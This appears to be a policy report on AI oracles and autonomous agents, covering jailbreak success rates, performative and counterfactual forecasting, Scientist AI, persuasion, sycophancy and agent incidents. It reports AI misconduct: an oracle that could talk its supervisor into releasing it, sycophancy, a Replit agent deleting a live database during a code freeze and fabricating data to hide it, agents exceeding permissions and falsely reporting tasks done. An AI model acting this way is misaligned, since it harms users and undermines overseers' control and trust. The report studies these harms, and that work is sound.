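Some of an oracle's users will search for questions that get past its safeguards, whereas other drivers rarely try to make a robotaxi crash. Bengio and colleagues report that one competition found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI products. Once someone publishes a method that works, everyone else can copy it, so a long clean record can suddenly become irrelevant. The record may also omit harm that has already happened, because a developer may never learn that an answer helped a poisoner, while a car crash leaves wreckage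 and usually witnesses. Tests before release are also less reliable than they used to be, because models can often distinguish tests from real use.

Developers can measure how much work it takes an expert to break the safeguards, and they have greatly increased that amount of work. To estimate the risk of major harm, they would also need to know how many people will try, how much the answers would help them, and how many would then succeed. Those figures are mostly guesses. There is no credible bound on the risk of major harm from an oracle open to the public.

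### Weak general agents

A weak general agent is easier to measure in one respect, because its actions leave a log. If an agent does the same kind of bookkeeping task 3,000 times for a company without a serious error, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. That number is useful to the company as long as the next task resembles the earlier ones, but it isn't much use to another customer who wants the agent to manage a website. Hostile people can also reach an agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page it will read.

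Permissions can partly substitute for an operating area. Suppose the scaffold lets an agent read files, draft emails that a person must send, and spend up to $100 a day. If the scaffold enforces those limits reliably, the agent can't delete the company's records or spend $10,000 in a day, however incompetent it is. This caps the direct damage without an estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes, and code that checks permissions is short enough that formal verification may be practical. Indirect damage is still possible, because the agent could put a false figure in a draft that a busy person sends. An authority could approve the agent with those permissions and require a new assessment before a customer widens them.

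## Can a system that only answers questions be dangerous in itself?

An oracle can do harm even if everyone who builds and uses it means well. People act on what they read, so an answer can change the situation it describes, and a forecast may turn out right only because people believed it. How dangerous an oracle is depends heavily on its training, which its capability profile doesn't show. Training that rewards a system for the effects of its answers can teach it to steer its readers, while training on a fixed record of the past creates much less pressure to do so.

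### Why answering looked safer than acting

The idea of an oracle is older than Aguirre's three circles. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an oracle as a system that answers questions. He contrasted it with a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next, and a "sovereign", which pursues broad aims without waiting for orders. A pocket calculator is an oracle for arithmetic by this definition, but Bostrom was mainly interested in an oracle that could answer almost any question.

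People can always ignore an oracle's answers. Its operators can run it on an isolated computer and limit its output to text, or even to "yes" and "no", whereas a genie confined this way would be useless. They can also ask several oracles the same question and compare the answers. Bostrom still saw dangers, because an oracle might manipulate its operators, and a truthful one would give its owners enormous power.

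Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly contained oracle has to send out its answers. They mention informal games in which one person plays an oracle and often persuades another, playing its supervisor, to release it. Since both players are human, this is weak evidence about machines, but it suggests that conversation alone can persuade someone who is on guard. Even without persuasion, an oracle can cause trouble with an answer as short as a single number.

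### Forecasts that make themselves true

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads people take, and share price forecasts change what people buy. The effect is common. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, claims that it occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people, which is a little too strong because a forecast that nobody acts on changes nothing.

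A bank run shows how much can depend on it. In a run, so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank runs out of cash. Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast *q* of the chance of a run, and readers react in such a way that the true chance becomes

*f(q)* = 0.05 + 0.9(3*q*² − 2*q*³)

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, tell the same story with a slightly different curve.

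| Published forecast | True chance once people have read it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 95% |

Three forecasts, about 6%, 50% and 94%, would be accurate, because after the oracle publishes any one of them, the chance of a run equals the forecast. Mathematicians call these the fixed points of the curve. Yet a forecast of 6% leaves the bank fairly safe, while a forecast of 94% almost certainly destroys it. Checking the oracle's record would not expose the problem. If it forecast 94% for a hundred such banks, about 94 of them would suffer runs, matching the forecast.

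Rewarding accuracy doesn't help either. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a run counts as 1, no run counts as 0, and lower scores are better. When a forecast *q* matches the actual chance of a run, its average score is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.056 at both 5.9% and 94.1% and 0.25 at 50%. A system rewarded for low scores would therefore do better at either extreme than in the middle, but would do equally well whether its forecast led to calm or panic.

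The outcome may instead depend on the first forecast. Suppose the developers watch what happens to many similar banks, retrain the oracle to match, and publish a new forecast. If the first forecast is 40%, the true chance is 37%, so the next forecast is 37%, followed by 32%, 27% and so on down to 5.9%. If the first forecast is 60%, the later ones rise through 63%, 68% and 73% to 94.1%. Nobody chose panic in the second case, and the training only corrected the oracle's errors.

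### Why the best score can go to a false forecast

The oracle can do even better on the Brier score by being wrong. If the true chance is *f*, the average score is

*f*(1 − *f*) + (*q* − *f*)²

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second how far the forecast is from the truth. A forecaster can normally reduce only the second, but one that influences the event can also reduce the first by making the outcome more predictable.

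In the bank example, the oracle gets the best possible score by forecasting about 1.4% or its mirror image, 98.6%. If it forecasts 1.4%, the true chance of a run is 5.1%, so it understates the danger by more than two-thirds. Its average score is still 0.049, better than the 0.056 it would get for the honest forecast of 5.9%, because the more reassuring forecast makes a run less likely.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means an honest forecast gets the best average score as long as forecasts don't affect events. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, this guarantee almost always fails once forecasts do affect events. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, but only by penalizing errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes,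 no rule can achieve this in general.

They suggest changing the training procedure instead. Developers would treat the true chance as fixed while they adjust the forecast, as in the retraining sequence above, so that training never rewards the oracle for moving the chance itself. This leads to honest forecasts, but the honest forecast might still be 94%, and an honest forecast may not be useful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples of forecasts that perfectly match the outcomes they bring about yet explain none of the variation in them.

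### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a different solution, the counterfactual oracle. Each time someone asks it a question, a random device decides whether people will see the answer. Usually they do, but the operators switch the oracle off first and give it no reward. Occasionally the device hides the answer from everyone, in what the designers call an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the hidden answer. If *I* is 1 for an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

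*R* = *I* × *S*(outcome, answer)

where *S* is a proper scoring rule. The best strategy is to report what would happen if nobody read the answer. The oracle can't know in advance whether an erasure will occur, so it has to answer as though one will.

An oracle that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer has no incentive to manipulate readers. A frightening forecast might cause a bank run, and a clever message might persuade an operator to connect the oracle to the internet, but neither can increase its reward. The designers deliberately assumed an oracle of unlimited intelligence that would escape if escaping increased its reward. The argument holds only if the automatic scoring system can't be manipulated.

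The design has several costs:

- The system can answer only questions that a machine can later check. To ask whether a medical treatment works, the operators must be prepared to test the treatment even when they haven't seen the answer.
- It learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, the developers need a hundred questions for each lesson.
- During an erasure, people have to go without the answer. They can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.
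- The forecast describes a world without the forecast, which may differ from the real one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the last of these drawbacks with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 would earn 7.8 if the oracle published a prediction of 6. Training reduced the network's error to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. For this company, only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true, and it would have raised the profit by 75%.

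For warnings, people often want a forecast of what would happen if no forecast were published. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that predictions of future risks ought to be self-negating. If a counterfactual oracle predicts a run on a bank and the central bank lends that bank enough cash to prevent it, the forecast was useful even though it turned out wrong. But publishing the forecast can also make a run more likely. On the curve above, if the chance of a run would be 70% without a forecast, publishing "70%" raises it to 76%, even though the oracle has no incentive to cause a run.

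The same paper by Armstrong and O'Rourke describes a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. This would prevent it from sending a long, manipulative message. It would help little in the bank example, where a plain "yes" could start the run, and its designers warn against asking questions of this kind.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build a very capable system that has no goals. He regards autonomous action as the central threat from AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed an alternative called Scientist AI. Its world model proposes theories that would explain the available data, and its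 inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If the evidence supports two theories roughly equally, the estimate should reflect both.

Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own, could help scientists choose between hypotheses and act as a guardrail on agents that do have goals. Before an agent deleted a set of files, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the deletion would cause serious harm, and ordinary software would block the deletion if that probability exceeded a limit that people had set.

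In July 2026 LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, published a detailed safety case for the part that makes predictions, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Most training text records what somebody said, which may be false. The proposed method would therefore turn a press release claiming that a bank is sound into a record that the bank's press office said so on a certain date. The predictor then has to estimate whether the bank is sound, as one possible explanation of the claim. Another is that the bank wants to reassure nervous customers. The predictor should therefore learn how far to believe such press releases, rather than learning to write them as a model trained to imitate the text would.

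The other main requirement is "consequence invariance", meaning training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause. Developers train it on a fixed dataset and can't choose between versions based on what happened after release. They may add later events to the data for a new version, but only as ordinary facts to explain.

The 2025 proposal handled self-fulfilling forecasts much as a counterfactual oracle does, by having the system predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. The 2026 version instead predicts the effect of publishing each possible forecast. If several would come true, separate software chooses among them by a written rule that people can inspect. For the bank, the rule could favour the forecast with the lowest chance of a run. An election is harder, because choosing between two self-fulfilling forecasts may also decide who wins. In 2025 Bengio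 and colleagues suggested withholding such forecasts, but if readers learn that an oracle does this only in certain situations, they can infer something when it withholds one.

### The argument that a dangerous predictor is unlikely

Even if training never rewards manipulation, it could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The safety case puts a limit on that probability:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

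*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by how well they perform in training. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Those figures are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way, which random errors rarely do. They also argue that *C* is small because nothing in training favours the dangerous predictors. But errors may not be independent, which is a problem for the claim about *R* as it is for safety figures for a fleet of robotaxis. A single flaw in how a neural network represents harm could make it misjudge thirty related plans at once.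 A regulator using the formula would need evidence about how real networks fail.

The paper concedes several other limits. It states what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. The predictor might also hold beliefs that it can't express in words, so its stated reasoning could leave out something important. Researchers call the problem of getting at such beliefs "eliciting latent knowledge". The safety case measures danger by what the data imply, so an honest predictor could approve a harmful action because its data contained no sign of the hazard. The argument doesn't cover hostile questions, interacting predictors, or agents that use the predictor as a component.

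Scientist AI also won't replace agents commercially, because customers pay for agents to get work done and Scientist AI only estimates probabilities. Bengio's answer is to use it as a guardrail that checks agents' plans. But an agent much more capable than Scientist AI may find a harmful plan that Scientist AI can't analyze properly and rates as safe.

### What LawZero has built so far

Most of LawZero's published work on Scientist AI is theory. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a formal safety argument that rests on assumptions, along with proposed experiments to test them. LawZero's research page also includes an experiment, but it used existing language models. LawZero researchers disturbed the internal signals of models from three families while the models processed a sentence, then asked the models which sentence had been affected. The models identified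 it easily, often with perfect accuracy. This is evidence about what models can detect in themselves, but it doesn't test whether a Scientist AI would be accurate or free of goals.

LawZero now has the money and computing resources to try building such a system. In July, Nvidia donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the system, according to LawZero (2026). LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, and in September it announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to CAD $300 million (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, nobody can say how such a system would compare with the leading models, which learn very differently.

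### Trained to predict or trained to please

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. They first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, then adjust it to produce answers that people, or other models standing in for people, rate highly. Neither stage produces the kind of predictor Bengio wants, because the first teaches the model what people would write, including their flattery and lies, and the second rewards an answer for its effect on whoever rates it.

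Suppose a bank customer asks whether her savings are safe and plainly hopes to hear "yes". An oracle trained to predict events would tell her the chance of a bank run is 6%, while one trained to please might learn to answer "your savings are safe" because that earns better ratings. Both have the same capability profile, so the same duties would apply to both under the Future of Life Institute's tiers.

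There is strong evidence that training for approval causes flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too agreeable, and the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Bengio and his colleagues cite research showing that flattery can harm psychologically vulnerable users by endorsing dangerous beliefs or plans. A model can learn to flatter without having a hidden goal if its training works as designed but rewards the wrong measure.

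The evidence on performative prediction is mixed. Ordinary forecasts clearly change what people do, but the claim that an AI would learn to choose self-fulfilling forecasts to raise its score rests on proofs and toy simulations. It also applies only if training rewards the system for outcomes it has influenced. Training on ratings given minutes after a conversation doesn't reward a system for influencing public events. Programs that choose which news to show people and learn from their reactions come closer to meeting this condition, and Armstrong and O'Rourke counted them as very weak manipulative oracles in 2017.

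The risk that a system has hidden goals is the hardest to assess. Language models have deceived their evaluators in tests, so a model sold as an oracle can also tend to deceive. But those models had learned from human text and rewards, so the results support Bengio's criticism of current training more than they support the fear that any sufficiently intelligent oracle will try to escape. They can't show that his alternative would work.

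A regulator that had to approve an oracle could ask the developer what information from the oracle's use goes back into training. The developer can answer from its records, which is far easier than proving that a model has no hidden goals. If users' ratings are used to train each new version, the regulator could require tests for flattery before every update. If later events are used in training, it could ask whether the oracle's published answers helped cause them.

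## What harm comes through the people who use an oracle?

An oracle only answers questions, but its users act on the answers. Someone who wants to hurt people can ask it for help, a political campaign can use it to change minds, and a well-meaning user can follow bad advice. Removing a system's autonomy does little to prevent these harms, because the user is the one who acts. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured how large these harms are, and the results depend heavily on how closely each experiment resembles ordinary life.

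### Help for people who intend harm

"Uplift" is the advantage a person gains from using AI rather than the internet alone. Researchers have studied it closely in biology because they worry that AI could help a novice make a dangerous virus.

Models do very well on written tests of the relevant knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory methods and fixing failed experiments, and leaves out openly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model of 2025 did better on it than 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a newer model scored 61% on a related test about human pathogens. Experts scored 31%, though each expert answered only a selection of the questions.

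Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use this knowledge. They gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several leading models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. AI gave no advantage on one long task for which every participant received the key published paper; people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. This result suggests that the models helped partly by finding research that was already public, though mistakes in running the task make it less certain.

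*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found much less uplift in a real laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless one. Half could search the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

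That is four people against five, so the trial can't rule out a real benefit. The AI group got further through most of the steps. When the researchers combined all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

A high test score doesn't by itself show uplift, because experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice has to work out what to ask, recognise a wrong answer, and then do the work by hand. In the trial, people with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others but chose the right ones about as often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a manual technique that is hard to describe in text.

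The trial probably understates the present risk, since the models of late 2026 are far more capable than those it tested. Its participants were also mostly undergraduates, and a trained biologist with bad intentions could ask better questions and catch more errors. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through making one dangerous virus, but this doesn't show that a novice could follow the guidance. Because an oracle leaves the manual work to people, its passivity gives some protection against novices but very little against people who already have laboratory skills. This is why Aguirre wanted closer scrutiny of virology systems than their number of strong properties would require.

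### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average. The model argued for one side of a political issue from a list of 707, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average persuasive conversation moved them 9.4 points further than a control group moved. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

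Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Asking the models to use facts and evidence worked better than asking them to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the most persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

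The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A truthful model could therefore be about as persuasive, if its developers could keep it accurate while it made dozens of claims.

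Some of the effect lasts. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000, but AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further. Its advantage came from speed and volume. AI wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

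Chatbots can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The information-heavy approach, among the best for changing opinions, was the least effective at getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a campaign might gain more by using a chatbot to mobilise supporters than to convert opponents.

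All these participants were in paid studies, and in ordinary life most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 existing users of a general-purpose assistant they had built. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

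The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. For a proposed payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion changed support by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation changed it by about 21. The main obstacle to hidden persuasion was finding a chance to raise the subject. After five weeks only a third of the first group had encountered it, and the share reached 60% only after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant. If the hidden arguments affected only that 60%, their effect on those people was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

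In another part of the experiment, closer to how people use an oracle, the researchers paid users to ask about social media and secretly gave some of them answers slanted in its favour. These users' views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations relative to those of users who got balanced answers, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A biased oracle is therefore likely to have the most influence on people who ask it about the subject of its bias, such as how to vote. Having to wait for questions limits its reach, whereas an agent could contact voters itself.

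### Wrong answers and flattering ones

In the novice study by Zhang and colleagues, participants also rated how confident they were in their answers. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. AI therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers, but those who used it were still overconfident.

Telling these people to trust AI less would not have helped, since those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Most of them tried to check the models' answers, yet they often scored lower than the models did alone. They had trouble knowing which answers to reject. Following advice that is usually good makes sense for test questions, but for a drug dose or a legal deadline, one confident error can matter more than many correct answers, and the person asking is often the least able to spot it.

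Flattering errors are harder to notice because the user wants to believe them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged that the poster behaved badly in all 2,000 cases, but on average the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of them.

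In one of their experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a franker one. People who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*) suggests this happened because the flattering model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

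The experiment measured what people intended to do rather than what they did, and it had no comparison group that didn't use AI. Still, participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more eager to use it again. Competition between developers may therefore not solve the problem, because a company that made its model less flattering could lose customers to one that didn't.

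### Matching safeguards to harms

Developers protect against dangerous requests mainly by training the model to refuse them and by running classifiers, separate programs that read the conversation and block forbidden content. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons requests for its Muse Spark model. An attacker who can keep trying could still succeed. If each reworded request had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can close a suspicious account, so the figure only illustrates why developers need to watch for repeated attempts as well as single requests.

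In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the novices who used AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Many of their questions could have come from an honest student, so the result shows how hard it is to filter knowledge that has both good and bad uses. It doesn't show that the same models would have helped with an obvious weapon. The researchers suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better than refusals, because an attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere. But a developer that did this would sometimes mislead a legitimate scientist by mistake, and users would have reason to doubt every answer on the subject.

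Vetted access works better for such knowledge. A developer can give detailed virology answers only to people whose identity and employer it has checked, and give everyone else a more restricted model. Aguirre recommends this kind of risk-based tiered access. Vetting burdens researchers outside well-known institutions, and it can't stop an approved user who turns out to be malicious.

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This reduces the need to judge each user's intentions, but it makes the model less useful for defensive research. A user may still be able to supply the missing documents in a conversation.

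These measures do little about persuasion, because a persuasive answer can consist entirely of ordinary facts about tax or housing. Labels don't seem to help much either. In one study, voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris still moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had the same effect whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human. Limiting an oracle to short, slow replies would remove much of its advantage over human persuaders, but also much of its usefulness.

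A legal duty to users is a more promising remedy for both persuasion and flattery. In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre proposes that AI assistants should have a fiduciary duty to put their users' interests first, as lawyers and trustees must do for their clients. A company that secretly instructed its oracle to favour a policy would clearly break this duty, and a regulator could check by demanding the instructions. Flattery is harder to judge, because the user may prefer it, and a court would have to decide when pleasing someone becomes acting against their interests.

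### When anyone can download the model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run and change the model, which weakens each safeguard in a different way.

| Safeguard | Harm it mainly addresses | What changes after open release |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Help for attackers | Users can train away the refusals and run the model without the classifiers |
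| Vetted access | Help for attackers | The developer can't control who obtains a copy |
| Filtered training data | Help for attackers | The gap in knowledge remains at first, but users can train the model on the missing material |
| Duties to users | Persuasion, flattery and bad advice | A company that offers the model as a service still has duties, but an anonymous operator can ignore them |

Persuasion doesn't require a large model. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open model small enough to run on a laptop and added a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A group running a deceptive campaign would therefore not need a leading company's permission, although it would still have to get people to talk to its chatbot.

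Aguirre wants strong restrictions on which models developers can publish, similar to those on publishing details of nuclear weapons and explosives. The main argument against this is that a few companies would control the most capable oracles and be well placed to slant the answers that millions of people receive. Aguirre doubts that open models would spread power much, since a few companies still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. The case for restriction is strongest for models that give substantial help with weapons, because one successful attacker could do enormous harm. Open models also create a risk of anonymous persuasion campaigns, but they give people an alternative to an oracle they don't trust.

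## What goes wrong when a general autonomous agent is not competent?

An incompetent general agent can lose money, delete records or hand private data to a stranger without anyone intending harm. The damage depends on what the agent can access as well as how often it errs.

### How small errors add up

By the formula *pⁿ*, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of finishing a 100-step task without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%.

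The formula assumes errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster because some jobs suit an agent better than others. Suppose an agent is 99.9% reliable per step on half its jobs and 98.1% reliable on the rest. Its average is still 99%, but it finishes 90% of the first group and 15% of the second without error, or about 53% overall. The formula therefore understates how many jobs go perfectly. It also doesn't measure how badly the other jobs can go, since an agent that misreads its instructions at step 3 may spend the next 97 steps doing the wrong job.

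Recovering from errors changes the result even more. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of success on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. This works only if the agent notices the error, can reverse the action, and doesn't make things worse with the repair.

Agents often make things worse when they try to get around a problem. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, such as reading a file or a web page, and made something ordinary go wrong, such as a missing file or a refused permission. Nobody attacked the agents, but in 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%) the agent did something that posed at least a medium risk, such as searching unrelated private files, weakening a security setting or trying to email outsiders. The exact share depends on what counts as unsafe, and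 another language model did most of the labelling, using categories the researchers had reviewed by hand.

In one early trial, an agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it downloaded every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One file contained a safety test with requests for help making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

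### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, attracted many users. It often repeated itself or strayed from its task, so it rarely got far enough to do much harm.

In early 2025 Operator, an experimental agent from OpenAI, spent $31.43 on eggs for a Washington Post reporter who had not authorised any purchase. The reporter had logged it into an online grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) points out that OpenAI had built in a safeguard to make Operator ask before irreversible actions such as payments.

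OpenClaw, free software that spread rapidly in early 2026, gave agents much wider access. It connects a language model of the user's choice to email, calendars, files and messaging apps, and by default prompts the model every 30 minutes to check for work. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent installed on a personal computer can normally reach all the files, passwords and services on it.

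### A shopkeeper with poor judgement

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers. It could email only Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* lists the agent's mistakes. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

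The shop lost money, but not much, because the business was little more than a fridge and some baskets. A display of each item's cost would have prevented many of the bad sales. Anthropic later added one, switched to newer models, and told the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that loss-making weeks then became rare. The agent still nearly made an illegal contract for onions, but an employee stopped it by pointing out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

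Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment led others to put AI in charge of stores and cafes within a year.

### False reports of success

Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, tested a coding agent from Replit in July 2025. The agent could change his live database as well as his code. On the ninth day, Lemkin found that it had deleted the database during a "code freeze", when he had forbidden any changes (Tom's Hardware). The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to The Greek Courier (2025).

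Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data to cover up what had happened (SFist, 2025). Press accounts collected by the AI Incident Database mention more than 4,000 fictional users. The agent told him that the database could not be rolled back, but he recovered the data by hand (Fortune, 2025). If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". A language model can produce a plausible apology whatever caused the error, so this is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. A better explanation of how it could happen is that the freeze was only an instruction, which no software enforced. Replit's chief executive later announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases would have protected the live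 records even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar false report when twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had an email account and could run any command on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. One researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash, which she did not own, and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it and approved a drastic alternative, it erased its own email set-up and reported that the password was gone. The message was still on the email provider's server, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the software. Either a tool for deleting emails or a rule that only the owner can approve destructive commands would have prevented this.

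### Mistakes that are hard to stop

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox in February 2026. She told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. The agent had followed this instruction for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it started deleting emails without asking. Yue tried and failed to stop it from her phone, then ran to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempted deletion.

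A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw compresses the older parts of a long session into a summary. Yue said that this compression removed her instruction. The test inbox was too small to trigger the problem, so weeks of good behaviour there were little evidence of how the agent would behave on the main inbox. Permission to read and label emails but not delete them would have prevented the deletions. A stop control outside the conversation would at least have limited them.

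### Instructions from the wrong person

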